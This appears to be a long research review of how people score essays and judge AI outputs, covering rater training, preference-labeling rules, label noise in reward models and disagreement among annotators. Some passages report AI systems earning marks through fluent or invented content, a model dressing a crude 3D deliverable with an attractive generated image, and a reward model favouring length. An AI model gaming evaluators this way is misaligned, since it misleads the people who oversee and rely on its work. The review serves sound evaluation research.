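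While scoring each essay, the readers also guessed whether a student or a machine wrote it, without being told the answer. A reader who thinks a machine wrote an essay may be less willing to call it creative, so the students' higher creativity scores are weak evidence that their essays were more creative. The spelling result is more reliable because readers had to count errors. The sample included only six student essays, two at each school level, so even the overall gap describes only this sample.

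### Teachers' scores for language and argument

If fluent prose doesn't mislead raters, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, they should rate machine essays higher on language than on argument. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) found a weaker version of this pattern in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. In their study, 111 German secondary-school teachers rated 270 essays on seven criteria from 0 to 6, without being told who or what wrote them. Students' essays averaged 3.69, while ChatGPT's averaged 4.36 with GPT-3.5 and 4.68 with GPT-4.

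GPT-4 outscored the students by the most on command of language, 5.25 to 3.90, and by a full point on logic and composition, 4.64 to 3.64. Its essays were shorter, averaging 254 words to the students' 339, so length can't explain its lead.

The students were not native English speakers, which may have widened the gap in language. The teachers weren't either, and they had just heard a lecture on how ChatGPT works. The teachers may have been right that GPT-4 argued better than these students, or a halo effect from its clean prose may have raised their scores for logic. Having teachers mark polished and clumsy versions of the same argument could separate these explanations, but Herbold and colleagues used the essays as they were.

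In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues came closer to controlling for quality. They chose student essays that had received a 2 or a 4 on a five-point English-test rubric and asked ChatGPT to write essays matching the descriptions of those scores. They used a scoring program to confirm that the student and ChatGPT essays were at similar levels. In the larger of two experiments, 200 experienced teachers rated one weak and one strong essay from each source on a scale from 1 to 7.

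Where teachers assumed that a student was the author, Fleckenstein and colleagues' regression implies the following averages:

| Intended level | Student essay | ChatGPT essay |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (2) | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Strong (4) | 4.5 | 5.9 |

Essays with supposedly equal scores received very different ratings. The teachers may have overrated the strong ChatGPT essay, or the scoring program may have underrated it. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the machine essays may really have covered a wider range of quality. They also used the same two ChatGPT essays throughout, so a peculiarity of either essay could explain the result.

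These teachers' guesses about the source did not affect their ratings, but such guesses may affect ratings where the rules forbid AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's program to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-generated. An officer shown one AI essay and one human essay would be more suspicious of the AI one about 70% of the time. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality.

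Suspicion should do less damage in preference annotation, where labelers know that a model wrote both answers. Isley and colleagues also found, more relevantly for annotation, that applicants' essays improved greatly in grammar, style and clarity after ChatGPT's release but only modestly in substance. A language model made these measurements, so they may contain the kinds of errors found in other scoring software.

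### Marking in real courses

Markers who know they are in an experiment may read unusually carefully. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) avoided this by submitting 63 sets of unedited GPT-4 answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading without telling the markers. The markers failed to detect 94% of them and, on average, graded them about half a classification boundary higher than students' answers. The grades alone can't show whether the AI answers deserved them.

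The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* describes a test of whether training helps markers recognise AI writing. The 43 markers each marked scripts for one or more of 59 questions. They marked five student scripts and three AI scripts per question, took a short online course, and then marked eight new scripts per question.

The course made markers better at detecting AI scripts, but they also began to see signs of AI too readily and wrongly accused many more students. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilots*, a summary by the study's funder, notes that the same signs appear in students' own answers, particularly weaker ones. Rater error training had a similar problem.

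AI answers passed on 58 of the 59 questions. The remaining question required students to act as a consultant and apply tools from the course. Its marking guidance was specific, and the marker applied it rigorously. One question can't establish that specific guidance was the reason, but *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health* (Wani, Liem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Blinded markers gave ChatGPT an average of 69% for an invented reflection on a work placement. They gave it 42% for database queries and 7% for assigning medical codes to described cases, where they could check the answers against fixed rules.

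The study covered only 18 AI submissions, and current models would do much better on the technical tasks. They would gain those marks by answering correctly, but a plausible story about a placement can earn marks without being true.

### What a revised rubric would need

A rubric for fluent writers should treat correct spelling and grammar as minimum requirements and move their points to qualities that still vary between essays. Hao recommends that scoring software put more weight on evidence, reasoning and depth. The revised version of the ETS study, *AI-generated Essays*, likewise recommends adding features that capture deeper thinking and reweighting the existing ones.

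New weights won't help much if raters still infer good reasoning from good prose. Trainers would also need new target scores and new sample essays, including polished essays with weak arguments and clumsy essays with strong ones. Gorman and colleagues' practice video follows the same principle.

Raters judging creativity need a clearer definition than a yes-or-no question provides. In *Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment on reasoning with AI, raters scored originality from 1 to 7, defined as novelty relative to templated answers. They studied shared examples and practised on 10 to 15 essays until they agreed closely enough to begin scoring. Their agreement doesn't show that they judged originality correctly, but the definition and examples gave them something specific to compare each essay with.

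Raters need to see many answers to the same question to make such a comparison, because an idea that seems original in one essay can appear in most of the others. Zhong and colleagues found that essays by GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini on the same prompt were especially similar in meaning, and Herbold and colleagues found that every ChatGPT conclusion began with "In conclusion".

The rubric should also ask for things raters can check, such as whether a quotation is real or a calculation follows from the data, but models may learn to satisfy these criteria. When Wani and colleagues divided assignments into parts and gave ChatGPT the marking rubric, its marks rose to as much as 80% on some reflective and descriptive tasks. Developers would therefore need to check the spread of scores on each criterion whenever the model changes, and replace criteria that no longer distinguish good answers from bad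 ones.

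## Experiments on training people who judge AI outputs

Many labelers lack the years of practice that professional essay markers bring to judging machine-written work, so developers have to train them. Researchers have compared trained and untrained evaluators in a few experiments.

### Telling machine text from human text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each of them to say whether a person or GPT-3 had written each of five passages. The passages were a little over 100 words long, and each evaluator saw only stories, only local news articles or only recipes.

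Untrained evaluators were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A separate group was right 57.9% of the time with passages from the older GPT-2.

Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new evaluators, who made 5,850 judgments after one of three short trainings:

- *Instructions* told evaluators to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
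- *Examples* had evaluators guess the source of three practice passages. After each guess they saw the right answer and an explanation.
- *Comparison* used the same three passages, each next to one from the other source. Evaluators guessed which of the two was the machine's, then saw the answer and the same explanation.

| Training | Accuracy overall | Stories | News | Recipes | Answers marked "definitely" |
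|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the improvement from examples was statistically significant, and only when the three kinds of text were combined. The pattern loosely fits Hauenstein and McCusker's finding that practice with feedback improves accuracy more than explanation does. It also fits Pulakos's finding that training should match the task, because the comparison group practised choosing between two passages and then judged passages one at a time. But the gap between 55% and 53% is small enough to be due to chance.

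Examples raised evaluators' confidence much more than their accuracy. The share of "definitely" answers went up by about 14 percentage points, and the share of correct answers by about 5.

The training also changed what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 comments from untrained evaluators and 150 from the examples group. Reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while reasons about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%. Many of the untrained evaluators had underestimated the model. One, reading a story by GPT-3, thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

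Raters who look at an answer's content can still misjudge it. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review psychological research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, which they describe as a form of halo effect. They recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and having evaluators check each one. This changes the task rather than training the rater, and it may be more dependable than warning raters about fluency.

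Three practice passages are very little training compared with the 45-minute sessions in Gorman and colleagues' experiments, so the small gains are weak evidence of what a full program could do. Clark and colleagues mention an earlier study in which trained evaluators recognised GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, although the task and participants were different. They also tried a more demanding exercise, in which evaluators rewrote passages to sound more human, but dropped it because fewer than 30% of the participants stayed and more than half of the work was unusable.

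Long exposure to machine-written text may teach people to recognise it, even though three examples did not. Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that people who frequently use language models recognise such text well. Few of Clark's evaluators could have read much of it in 2021. But frequent users chose to use the models often, so they may differ from other people in ways that training can't reproduce.

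Recognising a text's source is also a different skill from judging its quality. Someone could spot every machine-written essay by its stock phrases and still believe an invented quotation. Clark's experiment is useful mainly because each passage had a known source, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Agreement would have been a poor substitute for accuracy, since the groups that agreed more were not the more accurate ones.

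### Teaching people a rule for comparing

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that labelers tend to choose the option with the higher reward. When the options are long sequences of actions, such as two attempts by a robot at the same job, the developer must decide what quantity labelers add up over each sequence to compare them. If labelers use a different rule, the reward model will learn the wrong reward from their choices.

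Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to fix this mismatch by training the labelers. The labelers compared short clips from a simple video game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game.

One rule, *partial return*, favours the clip that scores more points. The other, *regret*, favours the clip that throws away fewer points compared with perfect play. If $r_t$ is the score on move $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most that a perfect player could still score from position $s$, then for a clip that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_T$

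$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

The regret formula holds when every move has a predictable result, as it did in the training experiments.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so a perfect player would score 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A, it drives three moves directly away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing.

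| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | –3 + 2 = –1 | –3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best score still available | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 – 41 = 4 | 45 – 45 = 0 |

Under the logistic formula, a labeler who follows partial return picks A about 88% of the time, because A's partial return is 2 points higher. A labeler who follows regret picks B about 98% of the time, because B's regret is 4 points lower. If an algorithm assumes partial return but the labeler follows regret, it will treat the choice of B as evidence that B scored more points, and may underestimate the value of coins.

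#### Learning the rule

In the main training experiment, three groups of 10 people learned how the game works and what everything in it is worth. One group also learned to calculate partial return, and another learned to calculate regret. Both of these groups saw a worked example and practised with feedback, much as in frame-of-reference training. Each person then compared 50 pairs of clips.

Both trainings brought people's choices significantly closer to the rule they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned rewards from these choices and checked how often the rewards led to nearly perfect play. Rewards learned from the regret group's choices did so more often than those learned from untrained people's choices. Rewards learned from the partial-return group's choices did so less often, even though that group had followed its rule as instructed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues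 therefore overstate their results when they conclude that all of the training improved the learned rewards.

They attribute the poor result to partial return, which can leave the true reward uncertain even when labelers apply it perfectly. For example, if two clips are equally long and both stop before the goal, adding 2 points to every move raises both scores equally, so the labeler's choice doesn't change. But each move would then add a point instead of subtracting one, and a vehicle trained on that reward might drive around forever.

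In a follow-up, people learned a rule in the vehicle game and then compared clips from a spaceship game with different point values. Partial-return training still shifted their choices, but regret training had no measurable effect. Regret is harder to calculate, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less to learn, because untrained people's choices were already close to those the regret rule would produce. The learned rewards improved in both groups this time.

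The researchers also tested whether changing the question would be enough without the training. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had a smaller effect on regret, and that effect could have been due to chance. The trained groups also saw reworded questions, so the wording may account for a little of their improvement.

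#### Following a rule and being right

The researchers could teach these rules because they had invented the game, so they could calculate the right choice for every pair and give perfect feedback. Nobody can calculate the regret of an explanation of why a loaf of bread failed to rise, so a trainer who wants labelers to prefer the better explanation first has to find out which is better.

Following a rule is easier to teach because the rule doesn't have to be right. The partial-return group learned its rule well but produced worse training data. Frame-of-reference training carries the same risk if the experts' standard is bad.

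The choice between these two rules matters less for ordinary chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that most preference training for language models treats an answer as a single step, which removes most of the difference between the rules. They expect their method to be more useful for models that work through long tasks.

### Judging projects against a professional's work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do freelance work, and its evaluators judge complete projects instead of clips or short passages. The test uses 240 real projects, such as product designs, animated videos and floor plans, each with the client's brief and the version a professional delivered. Three evaluators saw each AI version alongside the professional's, and each judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The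 majority verdict counted.

Before starting, evaluators studied videos and documents that taught them three things:

1. They should judge as a reasonable client would and set aside their own taste.
2. The professional's version sets the standard, including its faults. If it has a small flaw, the AI's version may have a similar one.
3. AI work tends to fail in certain ways. A model may supply an ordinary image where the client asked for vector graphics, fill a picture with unreadable text, or draw the same house differently in each view.

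The professional's version partly serves the same purpose as the sample essays that ACT gives its readers, because it shows what acceptable work looks like. However, such samples take a long time to produce, since the average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they switched to a single overall judgment with a written reason. Using a single judgment removes the halo effect between separate scores, but an attractive appearance can still sway that judgment.

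#### What 94% agreement means

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the training worked, because they would have agreed almost as often by chance. The best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and the others did worse. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time.

Many failures were obvious, so the evaluators were probably not accepting work at random. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. People need little training to agree that such work is unacceptable. The researchers also kept revising the instructions and auditing the evaluators until agreement on a sample of projects reached at least 85%. They had no untrained group for comparison.

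Agreement was lower when evaluators compared two AI versions of a project, which is closer to preference annotation. They could choose either version or call a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they picked among the three options at random. Two evaluators chose opposite versions in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one evaluator chose a version and the other called a tie.

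Unlike most annotation projects, this one also checked accuracy. The researchers reviewed every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also judged one randomly chosen comparison from each of 50 projects and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's success rate.

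#### When the outputs get better

AI agents no longer fail nearly every project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports a best success rate of 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, from comparisons that Anthropic published in November.

At that rate, two evaluators deciding at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement would now be much better evidence of a common standard. It would also be harder to achieve. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that as AI work improved, agreement would fall and evaluators would need more experience and time. Reviewing every accepted project also takes more work, with about 99 acceptances for one model instead of 6.

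A list of common failures may go out of date too. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge for these projects and adjusted its threshold on older models until it accepted about as much work as people did. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. One of those models, GPT-5.5, had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it had built was crude, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file.

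Human evaluators may have similar trouble with new kinds of failure, but the comparison can't show this because it treats their verdicts as correct. A trainer could test this by giving people the standard list of failures and then having them judge a newer model's work.

### Choices that people don't recognise

In all of these experiments, the researchers assume that an evaluator's answer reflects a judgment they made and could make again. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a method from psychology. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

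Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, Wu showed participants one of the two answers on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

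The 91% figure may overstate how confused people were. Only 21% of the written reasons clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may have answered from memory without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap but not bothered to object.

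The swaps also didn't change any labels, because participants had already made their choices. These participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is better evidence that labels are unreliable. Some of the disagreement is due to mistakes in the existing labels.

The experiment does cast doubt on treating a sensible written reason as evidence that a labeler made a considered choice. Developers often ask for written reasons, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Wu's participants wrote reasons for choices they hadn't made, and these were similar in length and writing time to their reasons for choices they had made.

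Wu did not vary the training, so the study can't show whether trained labelers would notice more swaps. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. Frame-of-reference training gives raters such criteria. A person who picked an answer because it listed three causes might be more likely to notice a swap that removes the list.

### Why accuracy checks missed the damaged labels

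Wu also asked what happens if some labels are wrong. He trained reward models on 160,800 labeled pairs from Anthropic, after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. He then measured how often each model gave the higher score to the labelers' choice in 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
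| 50% | 17.4 |

These figures are for the smaller of two reward models. Reversing half of the labels leaves no information in them, so accuracy falls to about 50%. With fewer labels reversed, accuracy falls surprisingly little, and a developer would be unlikely to notice a loss of 0.9 points.

Some arithmetic explains why. Suppose labelers prefer answer A to answer B with probability $P$, and someone reverses a share $s$ of the labels. A then wins with probability

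$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P)$$

If $P$ is 90% and $s$ is 10%, A still wins 82% of the time. As long as $s$ is below one-half, the answer that won more often before still does. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, so with enough labels it wouldn't change.

Wrong labels do shrink the gap in reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gap is the log-odds of winning, which falls from 2.20 to 1.52 in this example. In Wu's experiment, the smaller reward model's average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

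The smaller gap is not necessarily harmful by itself, though Wu treats it as damage. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the rewards, and in reinforcement learning a developer can make up for smaller rewards by weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. Aouad and colleagues likewise found that a reward model could learn from labels even when a third of them were wrong, as long as it had enough labels.

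A change in which output the reward model prefers is more serious, and accuracy can hide that too. With 10% of the labels reversed, the model changed its preference in 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the model must have gone from right to wrong in about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right in about 5.2%. Retraining on clean labels would also change some preferences, so the reversed labels can't account for all of the 11.3%.

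Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the chosen answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. Choosing with the clean model raised quality by 0.335 on its own scale. Choosing with the model trained on half-reversed labels did not improve quality, but that model's scores kept rising as the number of answers increased. It had learned to score longer answers higher, although its labels contained no information about quality.

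#### Mistakes on close pairs

Real labelers make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, and Elangovan and colleagues note that people's ratings are least consistent for work of middling quality. Because these mistakes aren't random, Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways. The reward model changed its preference in 23% of test pairs when he reversed the labels on the pairs with the clearest winners, and in 40% when he reversed the labels on the closest pairs.

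This test is extreme because it labels every close pair wrong, whereas labelers who guessed would get half of them right. Its errors resemble a shared bias more than random error. Still, the test gives trainers a reason to concentrate on close pairs. Training people to rate human work seems to help most with borderline performances. If the same is true of AI answers, training would help most where wrong labels do the most harm.

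Statistical tests can reveal reversed labels. Wu could detect even the 10% condition by comparing five reward models trained on its labels with five trained on clean labels. But developers seldom have a clean set of labels for comparison. A simpler check is to mix pairs with known answers into each labeler's queue, as testing agencies do with essays. This measures the labelers' accuracy directly, before developers train a reward model on their labels.

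### What these experiments left out

Practice with feedback is the only element of frame-of-reference training that these studies tested against an untrained group. The feedback in Clark's study was the true source of a passage, and in Hatgis-Kessell's it was a calculated score. Neither study showed people how their judgments of quality compared with experts', which is the central step in training essay readers.

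The studies also did not teach people to score AI answers on separate dimensions, using descriptions of strong and weak work on each. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to giving raters a common standard, but they deliberately avoided separate scores. None of the researchers brought trained people back weeks later to see whether their standards had drifted.

The most important missing test is whether training still helps raters after a developer has optimized the model further. Wen and colleagues' evaluators became much less accurate when the model changed, but they had received little more than a screening test. A researcher could repeat that experiment with two randomly assigned groups. One group would practise on the original model's answers and learn which were wrong and why. Both groups would then judge answers from before and after the model was optimized. If practice helps only with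 the earlier answers, developers will need new practice material for each version of a model.

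## Disagreement among raters and the question of whose standard counts

Before a trainer can tell labelers that they picked the less helpful of two chatbot answers, someone has to decide what "helpful" means. A similar problem arises in essay scoring and staff appraisal, even though testing agencies and employers appear to know what they are looking for. Older research on both shows that raters left to themselves disagree a great deal.

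### Essays and managers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 people grade 300 papers by college freshmen, with nine grades to choose from. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they graded by their own standards. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

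The median correlation between readers' grades was only 0.31, and more than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to individual readers. The correlations are more informative than the range of grades, because with 53 readers, a few eccentric ones are enough to give a paper seven different grades.

Diederich and colleagues found a core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought", each with its own grading standards. A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about correct grammar can both grade a paper carefully and still give it different grades. In an earlier and much smaller study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), Torgerson and Green also found broad agreement and three weaker groups, though they warned that the groups might be due to chance.

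Researchers disputed whether essays measure writing at all. Huddleston concluded in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* (1952) that measurable "ability to write" was no more than verbal ability. On that view, a cheaper test of verbal ability could replace the essay.

Job performance ratings depend even more on the rater. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two sets of ratings, each covering more than 2,000 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. Tendencies peculiar to individual raters explained 62% of the variation in the first set and 53% in the second, while the managers' performance explained 21% and 25%.

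Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues note in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that the statistical method behind these figures can give misleading results. Hoffman and colleagues used a different method in 2010 and still attributed 57.6% of the variation to individual raters. However, they attributed another 22% to whether the rater was a boss, peer or subordinate, which Scullen and colleagues had found to matter much less.

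Researchers also disagree about whether such differences are errors. A boss may see that a manager meets every deadline, while a subordinate sees how the manager treats people when a deadline is close, so their ratings can differ and both be right. Jackson and colleagues found in two further datasets that differences between positions were among the main contributors to reliable ratings.

### Settling on a rubric

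ACT's two readers, by contrast, almost always score an essay within a point of each other. Their six-point scale makes close agreement easier than Diederich's nine grades did, but the difference is still large. ACT achieved this agreement by deciding to test written argument and training readers to apply its rubric, not by discovering which school of thought was right. A reader who values wit above organization may be right about writing in general and still misjudge what earns a 6 on this test.

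ACT can defend that decision because the score has a stated use. Colleges want to know whether applicants can argue in writing, and the rubric describes that skill, though it would be a poor standard for judging poems.

Raters will sometimes disagree whatever rubric they use. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, argues that no rubric can cover everything a student might write, so raters have to fill the gaps. Combining their scores then hides the disagreement. If three raters give one essay 1, 3 and 5 and give another 3, 3 and 3, both average 3, and scoring software trained on the averages can't distinguish the two essays.

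Researchers have used similar methods to measure hate speech, a far more contested construct. The Measuring Hate Speech project broke hate speech into ten questions, about topics ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide, and 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments. A many-facet Rasch model, like the one in Cushing Weigle's study, separated each rater's severity from the hatefulness of the comment.

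*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gave the same questions to nine language models. The models agreed closely about whether comments called for violence, but the analysis showed that their answer options for that question did not form a properly ordered scale. Agreement alone therefore can't show that a rating scale works, even for a carefully defined construct.

### How often labelers disagree

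The labelers OpenAI screened for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same suppliers who took no screening test. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler judge each training comparison, and in those cases there was no way to tell from the data whether another labeler would have chosen differently.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels for each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if labelers disagreed about which answer was better, but excluded pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference.

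| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Labelers per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. ACT's readers reached 0.55 without that credit, so HelpSteer2's labelers probably agreed much less than essay readers do. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which made its labelers appear to agree more than they did.

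#### Correcting each person's scale

Some disagreement between scores only reflects how people use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried to correct for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. His model of the score that person $j$ gives to answer $i$ is

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j r_{ji} + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $r_{ji}$ is the reward model's score for the answer, $\beta_j$ is how generous the person is, $\alpha_j$ is how far apart the person spreads good and bad answers, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is the unexplained remainder.

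Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj combines each person's own estimate with the average for everyone. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much people really differ and $V$ is the uncertainty about this person. Suppose someone seems to score 12 points above average and $\tau^2$ is 100. If $V$ is 50, the weight is two-thirds and the correction is 8 points. If the person has given fewer ratings and $V$ is 300, the weight is one-quarter and the correction is only 3 points.

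Across 1,394 people, this method reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Correcting for generosity alone achieved most of that reduction. The correction did not change which of two answers had the higher predicted score, for much the same reason that severity cancels out in comparisons, so it can't settle a disagreement about which answer is better.

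Age, region, education, politics and fluency in English did not reliably predict how people used the scale. Gender did, but it explained less than 2% of the differences in generosity, so developers can't replace individual corrections with group ones. The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. It pulls raters with few ratings towards the average, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters when their views matter to a decision.

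### Carelessness, unclear instructions and values

When labelers disagree about which answer is better, one of them may have been careless, they may have understood the question differently, or they may want different things from a chatbot. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes more broadly between random disagreement and systematic disagreement, which a model can learn to predict.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs to find out what labelers might have disagreed about. A pair could have several causes:

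| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from labelers' errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a careless choice can't be distinguished from a considered one. If two labelers choose at random between a long answer and a short one, and pick differently, they will still appear to disagree about length. The table therefore shows what labelers could have disagreed about, but doesn't measure how many had a considered view.

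#### Carelessness

A developer can check for carelessness by showing labelers the same pair twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research in which the same people gave nearly unrelated answers to political questions months apart. Many had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Labelers may do the same, especially on unfamiliar moral questions. They may also form an opinion on the spot, so a different wording would produce a different choice.

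When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were right. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so removing these annotators may have changed which opinions counted, as well as how careful the remaining answers were.

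#### Unclear instructions

One labeler may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Showing each labeler the same pair twice won't reveal this, because a labeler can apply the same reading both times. The developer has to ask labelers what they think the word means, or clarify the instructions and see whether disagreement falls.

Users' requests can also be ambiguous. In one of Zhang's examples, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the model described what such a server does, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rule for handling ambiguous requests would help labelers choose consistently.

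#### Values

If labelers answer consistently and understand the question in the same way but still disagree, they probably differ in values. One pair of answers in the study responded to a request for help with a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refused, and the other treated the request as an interesting design problem. Labelers could study both carefully and still disagree about which a chatbot should give.

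Frame-of-reference training could also produce agreement here, by teaching everyone to apply the trainer's values. If labelers disagree less after training, the developer still needs to know whether they became more careful, understood the question better or set their own views aside.

#### What the software does with a split

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the opposite view to Zhang's. It treats disagreement as a sign of unreliable labels, estimates each annotator's reliability and infers a single true label. This makes sense when carelessness causes the disagreement. But if such a method measures reliability by how often annotators agree with one another, an annotator who consistently holds minority views will look careless.

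Standard reward models don't preserve disagreement among raters either. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the rewards for two answers could identify pairs on which people strongly disagreed, and it did slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predicted a range of opinions for each answer did better. An LLM judge picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed (73.8%) as in those on which they agreed (73.1%).

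When people disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who uses such a judge takes a side in that disagreement, perhaps without realising it.

### Three roles for labelers

What a developer should do about a difference in values depends on why it consulted labelers in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

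- *Extension.* Labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with.
- *Evidence.* Labelers supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers.
- *Authority.* Labelers decide how the model should behave because they represent the people it affects. Their decision counts even if the designers would have chosen differently.

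InstructGPT is an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When screening candidates, they compared the candidates' judgments with their own, and agreement below 75% counted against a candidate. They also scored the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

The 75% threshold was demanding, given that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but this suggests that a candidate could fail by disagreeing on questions that also divided the researchers.

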